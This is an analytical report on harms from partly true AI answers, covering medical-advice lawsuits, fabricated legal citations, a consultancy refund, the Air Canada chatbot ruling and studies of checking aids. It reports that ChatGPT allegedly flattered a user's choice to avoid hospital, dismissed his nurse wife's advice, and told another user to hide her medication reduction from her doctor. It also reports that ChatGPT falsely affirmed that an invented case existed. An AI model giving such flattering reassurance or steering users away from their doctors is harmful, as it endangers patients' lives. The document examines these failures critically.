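| Tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous" | False, if the pain came from the clots, as the complaint alleges |

The last exchange took place hours before the embolism. Clots that reach the lungs often form in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis, so a doctor might have taken new groin pain seriously in someone who had barely moved for a month.

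The false statements in the table are consistent with one another. If Winters had dysautonomia, dizziness was to be expected, rest seemed sensible and a new ache was probably minor. He would have had to doubt the diagnosis before he could see the danger in the other statements. He did notice one contradiction, when ChatGPT recommended drugs after steering him away from them. ChatGPT said that his body had first needed to stabilise without medication. In the experiments on explanations, contradictions were among the few things that led people to reject wrong answers, but here a plausible explanation made the advice seem consistent.

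Much of what ChatGPT allegedly wrote was reassurance, which readers can't check the way they can check a dose. When Winters admitted he was afraid, it replied that "fear feels like wisdom right now". It told him he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. On the day of the embolism, it wrote, "God did not design your body to endlessly fail".

Reassurance also affected the last step, when other people might have intervened. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* observes that Winters wanted reassurance and got it. When he told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave" and said that most people, including church members, didn't understand it. After the embolism, his wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to attend the rehabilitation programme his doctors had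 recommended, but ChatGPT allegedly warned him that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

The complaint is less convincing where its lawyers state that ChatGPT advised him to wait for another eight to ten episodes before treating his condition as serious. Quartz (2026) similarly reports ChatGPT's advice as being that the condition would not merit professional attention until then. But the message quoted in the complaint is only about how many episodes might leave him permanently bedbound. It did not tell him to avoid doctors until he had had that many, though it was still poor reassurance for a man with undiagnosed dizziness.

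The cause of the embolism is also uncertain. Winters's doctors thought that a series of smaller embolisms might have caused the symptoms he took for dysautonomia. If one of them caused his first dizzy spell, he already had clots before he settled in the recliner, and his immobility can't explain them all. In that case, the delay in diagnosis may have done more harm than resting did. He also got false reassurance from people as well as ChatGPT, since the emergency crew had found him stable and, by his account, doctors had largely dismissed his earlier symptoms for years.

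OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Quartz reports that he also pointed to the company's terms of service and said newer models are better at recognising when a user needs medical attention. OpenAI has added that attributing people's medical decisions entirely to chatbots oversimplifies the issue. But the company also invites users to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health, a service that Winters wants the court to suspend until independent evaluators have reviewed it.

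### The epilepsy medication lawsuit

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after reducing her epilepsy medication. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the main allegations.

Wan had been taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, again running on GPT-4o, gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January.

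The speed may have been the correct part of this plan. In its 2025 label for the drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures, and recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. The 25-day plan meets that minimum. If Wan had compared the schedule with the label, she might well have found it cautious. But the label gives a safe pace for patients who have a reason to stop. It can't be used to decide whether a particular woman with epilepsy should stop, or what would then control her seizures.

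*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an exchange in which a woman named Wan asked ChatGPT whether she could cut her antidepressant pills herself without telling her doctor. Her earlier conversations had allegedly made it seem normal to change a dose without a doctor. ChatGPT reportedly replied that she could, and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Patients do sometimes cut their own pills, and some doctors may accept it. But the term makes an unsupervised change sound like an established method, and several medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had never heard of it.

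Wan had a doctor's appointment on 29 January, about halfway through the plan. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her beforehand not to disclose that she was reducing the drug. She declined a blood test for her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT praised the decision. If this is accurate, it is the most harmful part of the alleged advice, because a doctor who knew about the plan or saw a falling drug level could have corrected the other mistakes.

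She died on or about 12 February, around two days after a 25-day plan would have ended. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis made when an examination finds no other cause of death. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the bottom of the laboratory's range.

The blood level supports the claim that Wan had greatly reduced the drug. It is harder to show that she would have lived if she had kept taking it. People with epilepsy also die suddenly while on medication, especially if they have frequent seizures, and Wan's drugs had been working less well since about 2021, when she began to have seizures almost every day. Her parents allege that the reduction contributed to her death, not that it was the only cause.

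Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told the *New York Times* that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Pusateri's reply addresses the risk to current users but not the older model's answers to Wan.

The plaintiffs in both suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* links this accusation in Wan's case to the schedule. Courts have not settled whether such a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that people misuse. A partly true answer complicates the first two classifications because much of the disputed advice would have been acceptable for another patient.

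### What controlled studies add

Individual cases can't separate the effect of the advice from everything else in a person's life. Experiments can, although nobody in them gets hurt.

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

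| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could identify the conditions when given the whole scenario, but participants often left out details. The replies also tended to mix good and poor suggestions, and participants had trouble telling which to follow. In one case, two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

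In this trial, therefore, much of the problem arose at the first step, before the user had any advice to believe. Tests in which a model answers exam-style questions can miss this problem, because they leave out the patient who doesn't know which symptom matters. The models in the trial are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but the trial can't show how much this would help.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Shekar and colleagues examined the second step, belief. They asked 300 people without medical training to evaluate answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online platform. The rest came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'.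 Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek care they didn't need.

Participants in this study judged written answers without knowing who wrote them, so their ratings show that an inaccurate answer can look as good as a doctor's, but not that people prefer a machine to their own physician. Kopka and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they summarise an MIT study, apparently this one, as showing that patients often trust AI recommendations more than those of clinicians even when the AI is wrong. The participants also had no illness of their own and no treatment to start, so they may not have acted as they said they would.

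Neither experiment measured how often models give dangerous advice. The NOHARM study, whose first version appeared in December 2025, tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The models' recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the errors.

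The 22.2% is the upper end of the range, and the cases were difficult enough for a doctor to want help, so it doesn't represent the risk of asking an ordinary health question. The share of omissions matters more for readers, because if a model recommends three sensible tests and leaves out the urgent one, a patient can check every recommendation and find nothing wrong. The alleged advice to Wan had a similar gap, since it gave a correct pace for reducing a drug but didn't warn against stopping it alone.

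### The cost of rejecting good advice

The NOHARM study also found that the best models gave safer recommendations than generalist physicians. A patient who ignores every chatbot can therefore also be harmed, if the chatbot's advice was right and the patient followed worse advice or had none.

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in October 2026, reports a study of diagnosis in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

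| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases, but in at least 47% of these cases the system was right and they were wrong. Someone who rejected the system's diagnosis in favour of the physician's would have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one far more often than the reverse.

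The result is consistent with Bean and colleagues' findings, because MAI-DxO chose its own questions and the simulated cases supplied the answers, while participants in the British trial had to work out for themselves what to mention. A system that questions users well might have asked the man who wanted to replace chloride what he planned to do with it. But a simulated patient doesn't hide a reduced dose or put off a test, and the study measured correct diagnoses, not whether anyone got better. Results for publicly available products are less encouraging. The Next Web mentions February 2026 research in which ChatGPT's health tool often gave poor advice, especially in emergencies.

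Trusting a piece of advice and distrusting it seldom carry equal risks. If a chatbot wrongly sends someone to hospital, they usually lose a day and may get a large bill, but if it wrongly tells them to stay at home, they may die. A user can reasonably follow advice to seek urgent care without checking it, but demand much better evidence before accepting that a new symptom is harmless or that a prescribed drug is unnecessary. In both lawsuits, the alleged advice was of the second kind.

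### Why case reports give no rate of harm

Researchers can't use case reports and lawsuits to calculate how often AI health and safety advice injures people. These sources cover only a small, unrepresentative share of the injuries and don't show how many people received the advice.

OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Suppose the figure is 200 million. If one in a million of them were seriously injured as a result, there would be 200 injuries a week, or more than 10,000 a year. At a risk of one in a hundred million, there would be about 100 a year. A few published cases are compatible with either rate, because most injuries would never be reported in a journal or a court case.

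Doctors can report an injury as chatbot-related only if they connect it with a chatbot. The man with bromism at first told the hospital that he took no medication or supplements, and his doctors learned about ChatGPT only after he had begun to recover. They published the case partly because the poisoning is rare today. A patient who followed a chatbot's advice and stayed home too long with an infection looks like any other patient who came in late.

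Good outcomes are recorded even less often. Someone who goes to hospital in time because a chatbot recognised the signs of a stroke has no reason to sue, and doctors seldom publish such cases. It is also unclear what injured users would have done without a chatbot. Winters had spent many hours researching his symptoms online before he used ChatGPT, and might have stayed at home anyway.

A reliable estimate of this harm would need a large sample of people chosen before anything went wrong. Researchers could ask permission to link their chat logs with their medical records, have doctors judge the advice without knowing the outcome, and compare the results with those of similar people who used search engines or a telephone advice line.

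## Economic harm in courts, companies and everyday work

Partly true answers also cost people money in three ways. Suppose a restaurant owner pays a consultant to recommend a site for a second branch, and the consultant copies the wrong rent from a chatbot into the report. The owner can demand a refund if she finds the mistake, but she may sign a lease she can't afford if she misses it. Checking the report's figures also takes hours of work, whether or not it uncovers a mistake.

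Penalties and refunds are the best-documented losses, because courts publish the penalties and newspapers report the refunds. Losses from bad decisions based on unnoticed errors are rarely recorded, because nobody connects them with the AI's answer. In the experiment with AI financial advisers, the researchers detected the participants' poor rankings of shares only by comparing them with an expert's ranking.

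### Invented cases among real law

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed a two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. They supported this with court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, as Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023).

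Steven Schwartz, who researched the brief, first told ChatGPT to argue the point. It described the treaty and bankruptcy law in general terms and stated that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline, but cited no cases. When he asked for cases, it supplied several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

| Part of the *Varghese* decision | What was real | What was false |
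|---|---|---|
| Judges | All three exist | One sits on a different appeals court, and none of them decided such a case |
| Subject | The treaty, and the automatic halt to lawsuits when a defendant goes bankrupt | The ruling that connected the two |
| Docket number and law report reference | Both belong to real cases | Neither case is *Varghese* |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, cited in support | The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996 | ChatGPT described a 2008 appeals court decision, and the real case did not discuss the halt |
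| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, cited in support | The name and reference are correct | The quotation does not appear in it |

The decision also had flaws that a careful reader could have noticed. It began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then discussed an airline's refusal to let Anish Varghese board an overbooked flight. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish". But Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research database gave him limited access to federal cases.

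Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in the database but couldn't find *Varghese*. His testimony left unclear whether he searched for it before first citing it or only before sending the court its supposed text. He assumed that it might be unpublished or hard to access. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after reading it for "flow" and grammar. When Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". This was not an independent check, because the answer came from the same source as the error.

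Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions. Much of the penalty was for what they did after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem then, but they stood by the cases for another two months.

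### How many cases, and how large the penalties are

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, a rise of about five a day, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More judges and opponents now look for false citations, so the rise doesn't measure how much more often lawyers file them.

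The typical penalty is modest. Of the 587 lawyers' entries, 158 (27%) record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. These sums include both fines and orders to pay an opponent's legal fees. Many other entries record a warning or a demand for an explanation. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and attend a three-hour course.

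ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that American courts imposed at least $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, but two cases account for about 96% of that. The tally is also incomplete. It lists $250 for February, although the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 that month in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

The larger of the two cases is *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, and it holds the record among American entries on Charlotin's list. Joanne Couvrette was suing two of her brothers. Three briefs filed for her cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed eight false quotations to real authorities. In December 2025 Judge Mark Clarke fined her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, and in March 2026 he ordered Brigandi and a second lawyer to pay $94,704.38 of the other side's legal fees. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*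 gives the breakdown:

15 cases × $500 + 8 quotations × $1,000 + $94,704.38 in fees = $110,204.38

Clarke took the amounts per case and per quotation from an Oregon appeals court. He added the fees because lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living", and a lawyer who knew the amount in advance might decide that a fake case was worth $500.

Clarke also dismissed Couvrette's claims for good. She had sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Clarke never ruled on whether she deserved any of it, so the value of what she lost is unknown, but it may have been far more than her lawyers had to pay. He held her partly responsible because of unrebutted evidence that she was probably the one who used AI to draft the briefs. Brigandi, who had taken the case for free, told the court in July that he had never used AI.

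Brigandi had tried to fix the briefs, but he removed what looked invented and left false claims about the law. He deleted the fake cases but kept the legal statements they had supported, and in one passage he removed only the quotation marks from an invented quotation. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who made a similar correction to a brief that cited real cases. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, removed the quotation marks but kept an inaccurate account of what the judges had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

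### When checking the citations pays

Suppose a lawyer values her time at $200 an hour and an AI draft saves her three hours, or $600. Checking the draft's 12 citations takes an hour, which reduces her gain to $400. If each citation has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If filing a draft with any false citations always led to a single $5,000 penalty, skipping the check would save her $200 and cost her about $2,300 on average.

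Courts and opponents miss some false citations, and some that they catch don't lead to a fine. The table's last column shows how likely a penalty must be, if a brief contains a false citation, for the check to be worth $200 of her time.

| Chance that each citation is false | Chance of at least one in 12 | Average penalty if courts fine every such brief | Checking pays if the chance of a fine is above |
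|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | $2,300 | 9% |
| 1% | 11% | $570 | 35% |
| 0.5% | 6% | $290 | 69% |

At a 5% error rate, a lawyer who skips the citation check can expect to lose more than she gains, unless she is very unlikely to be fined. At 0.5%, she might well skip it if she cared only about the fine. Nobody knows the true chance of a fine, because false citations that no one challenges go unrecorded.

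The size of the penalty also matters. At a 5% error rate, 12 citations contain an average of 0.6 false ones. If courts charged only $500 for each false citation, the average fine would be $300 even if they caught every one, and the lawyer would save money on average by skipping the check whenever courts caught fewer than two thirds. This is consistent with Clarke's reason for adding legal fees.

The table leaves out the client, who may have much more at stake. If the claim is worth $100,000 and the court throws out one in a hundred cases in which a brief has a false citation, the client loses about $460 on average, more than twice the cost of the check.

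The 5% rate is an assumption. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. But that article counted answers with hallucinations rather than individual citations, and it tested older products, so its figures don't fit the formula.

An hour also allows only five minutes per citation, which is enough to confirm that a case exists and search it for a quotation, but not to read a long decision. In the trademark case Failla described in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words attributed to them. A lawyer who searched only for the case names would have caught the nonexistent cases but missed the false quotations.

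### What clients, opponents and courts lose

The client in that case lost because of its lawyer's conduct. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of several sellers that a toy company was suing. He kept filing papers with false citations after Judge Failla had warned him, so the judge struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, without ruling on whether its defence was any good.

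Another defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, had found the errors two days after Feldman filed the brief, and sent him a list. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft, but MacMull refused. In what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opponents don't always recover the cost of finding such errors.

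Courts can't bill anyone for the time they spend checking filings. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in briefs about a fireworks show in Tennessee. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* notes that the judges had to verify each citation individually. That work took time away from other people's cases. The judges fined two lawyers $15,000 each, payable to the court, and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees, which came to more than $30,000.

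Some of the citations in those briefs were correct. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, rejected any suggestion that they compensated for the false ones. He also thought that some legitimate case law might have supported the appeal, although the appeal failed. The client's lawyers therefore used invented arguments where they might have made real ones. The lawyers refused to say whether they had used AI, and LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that they had.

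False citations do not always change a case's result. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits", and the judge who imposed the $1,000 fine granted part of that lawyer's motion. The worst outcomes seem to occur when a lawyer denies the problem or repeats it.

People who represent themselves in court bear both the lawyer's risks and the client's. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, argues that many of them turn to cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer.

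### Deloitte's refund

When a consultancy delivers a report, there may be no opponent looking for mistakes. The Australian government paid Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, included three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. In the corrected version, Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

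Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted journalists. He was an outsider with the relevant expertise, and he did the checking unpaid. The government had commissioned the review, paid for most of it and put it on a public website, where the errors stayed for about three months.

Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). It kept the earlier instalments, so the government paid most of the fee for a report whose references it could not trust. False references don't make a report's recommendations wrong, but these errors meant that somebody had to examine the evidence, and officials pay for such a review partly to avoid doing that themselves.

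### A chatbot that misstated a real policy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot correctly replied that the airline offered such fares, but wrongly added that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy did not allow claims after travel.

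Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when passengers had to apply. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the bereavement fare within a week and spent months trying to get the money. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

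Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had carelessly given misleading information, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this had caused a loss. The airline argued that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one part against the other. He set the damages at the difference between the two fares, including taxes and charges:

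$1,630.36 paid − $979.48 at the bereavement fare = $650.88

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and tribunal fees. The sum was tiny for an airline, but Moffatt waited 15 months for it. A customer who put even a modest value on their time might have given up, and the airline would have kept the money.

It is unclear whether the chatbot's wrong reply was an AI hallucination. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, so a person may have written the reply wrongly. News reports often describe it as a hallucination. For example, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy "fabricated". Rivers's reasoning did not depend on the cause.

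### Who answers for an AI tool's mistakes

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, so Business Law Today treats this one as a helpful reminder to companies.

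American appeals courts reached a similar position on lawyers in 2026. In June, the Ninth Circuit held in *Lnu v. Blanche* that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, so it generally doesn't matter whether an AI tool or a person invented the citation. The court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, largely because they had not been honest about the errors.

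In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted provider sells the AI tool. A lawyer in the case had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the court found that leaving staff to supervise the AI's work was not enough.

Judges differ more on lawyers who lend their names to someone else's brief. Timothy Murphy, the second lawyer in the Oregon winery case, had to pay $14,205.66 of the fees although he had neither written nor signed the briefs. Clarke ruled that Murphy had deliberately exercised no oversight, but added that a local lawyer doesn't ordinarily have to verify every citation. The judge in the Delaware case didn't penalize the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

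The duty to check therefore depends on the user's role. Moffatt could rely on the airline's chatbot without opening the link below its answer, while a lawyer has to read every case before citing it. In each of these disputes, the business that provided the chatbot, the professional who used the tool, or the client bore the loss. None of these rulings made the company that developed the AI model pay or decided whether it should.

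### Time spent correcting AI output

Most errors at work never reach a court or a customer, because a colleague fixes them. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Respondents estimated that dealing with each instance took an average of one hour and 56 minutes.

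The researchers combined these estimates with people's reported salaries and arrived at a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, of whom 41% are affected, they calculated an annual loss of more than $9 million:

10,000 × 41% × $186 × 12 months ≈ $9.2 million

The $186 estimate is calculated correctly, but it relies on people's recollections. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop, and they couldn't always know whether a colleague had used AI. People also spent time fixing colleagues' poor work before chatbots existed, and the estimate doesn't subtract that time. BetterUp, whose research group ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, sells coaching to employers.

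The survey is more useful for showing who does the work. The sender saves time by passing on an unchecked draft, the recipient spends nearly two hours on it, and the employer pays for both people's time. The sender is best placed to catch the error but has little reason to look for it, like the employee who skips a check because the client would bear the loss.

Workday, which sells personnel software, estimated in *Beyond Productivity* (2026) that correcting and rewriting AI output uses up nearly 40% of the time that AI saves. A worker who saves ten hours would therefore keep about six. The estimate, based on a survey of 3,200 people, means that AI still saves users time overall. This doesn't conflict with the other survey, which counted what recipients lose rather than weighing users' losses against their gains.

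Both surveys depend on people knowing how AI affects their time, and a field experiment suggests they may not. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the research group METR, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

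Screen recordings showed that some of the time went to reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, which took about 9% of the programmers' working time. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The programmers were a small group working on code they knew well, so they had less to gain from AI than most people would, and the tools date from early 2025. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in 2026 that these probably do save such programmers time. It could not measure how much, partly because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

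## Which aids to checking reduce errors, and what they cost

The programmers in METR's experiment had to find the faults in the AI's work themselves. Designers have tried to make this checking easier, for example by colouring doubtful claims, wording them less confidently or showing evidence beside them. A good aid helps people catch more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones or spend much more time.

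These aims often conflict. In Irons and colleagues' experiment with news articles, people who saw passages from the article caught roughly twice as many wrong answers as people who saw an AI explanation, but they also rejected more right answers and took longer. If 30 of an AI's 100 answers were wrong, users who saw the passages would catch about 12 more errors but reject about 10 more right answers. If only five were wrong, they would catch two more errors and reject 13 more right answers.

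An aid increases the share of good decisions when:

error rate > L ÷ (G + L)

Here G is the increase in the share of wrong answers that people catch, and L is the increase in the share of right answers that they reject. When people see passages instead of AI explanations, G is 41 percentage points and L is 14, so passages lead to fewer mistakes if the AI is wrong more than about 25% of the time. This rule leaves out time and counts both mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 3%.

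### Colouring doubtful claims

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how people cope with AI errors without aids. They asked 90 people in the United States to choose delivery vehicles from five pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others an AI tool based on GPT-3.5.

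| Measure | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice on the last pair | 93% | 47% |

The researchers picked the last pair of vehicles because the AI tool tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up, but the task required the space with them folded down. The figure was a real measurement of the right car, so it looked plausible. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong comparison, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

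In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool that could colour the measurements in its answers. It ran on an older model, GPT-3, because the researchers needed the probability that the model assigned to each number. The tool marked a number red if that probability was 50% or less. One group saw only the red marks, a second also saw the remaining numbers marked green, and a third saw plain text. The table shows the results for the last of three pairs, where the model's first answer was often wrong.

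| Colouring | Right choice | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

Colouring doubled the share of right choices because more people asked again when they saw red, but it also made them slower. On the two easy pairs, all three groups were about equally accurate, so there was no sign that colouring made people reject right answers. The group with both colours was slightly slower on these pairs.

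The experiment's conditions were unusually favourable to colouring. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last pair, so the wrong numbers were likely to be red, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right ones. Even so, more than 40% of the people with coloured numbers chose the wrong vehicle.

Less accurate highlighting may have greater drawbacks. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

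### When the colouring misses an error

The paper on *SpanUQ* (2026), a method that scores the uncertainty of separate parts of an answer, warns that when uncertain parts are marked, readers may assume someone has checked the rest. This warning is an argument rather than a user-test result, but it follows from the purpose of the marks, which is to help readers decide what to check.

Suppose an answer makes 30 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true. A tool marks some of the false claims and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. The reader spends two minutes on each marked claim, corrects any errors and accepts everything else.

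| What the reader checks | Average time | Chance that a false claim remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 60% |
| Marked claims, if the tool marks 20% of false claims | 6 minutes | 52% |
| Marked claims, if the tool marks 70% of false claims | 7 minutes | 24% |
| Every claim | 1 hour | 0% |

Even the imperfect tool in the third row is well worth using for a reader who would otherwise have checked nothing. But if a lawyer who used to check every claim now checks only the marked ones, the chance of at least one error rises from zero to 24%.

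A tool can easily end up in the second row if most of a model's errors are confident ones. Some tools estimate uncertainty by generating an answer several times and comparing the results. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, these tools find no differences and rate the claim as certain. *SpanUQ* documents this failure. Such tools would probably flag an invented birthday that changes with each attempt, but would miss a wrong date for the first over-the-counter ibuprofen if the model always gave 1969.

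### Expressing doubt in words

A chatbot can also begin a doubtful answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on this wording, in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. One group saw some answers that expressed doubt in the first person, and another saw some that used impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table compares the answers with and without doubt in each group.

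| Group | Answer expressed doubt | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | No | 44% | 8% | 2.00 |
| First person | Yes | 52% | 11% | 2.19 |
| Impersonal | No | 33% | 5% | 1.84 |
| Impersonal | Yes | 48% | 17% | 2.23 |

Both kinds of wording helped people catch wrong answers but also led them to reject more right ones. By the rule above, first-person doubt improves decisions if more than about 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong, and impersonal doubt does so if more than about 43% are wrong. These thresholds are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and used only eight questions, but they suggest that a chatbot should use such phrases only for answers that are quite likely to be wrong. If a chatbot that was right 95% of the time hedged every answer, the hedging would lead users to reject more right answers than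 wrong ones.

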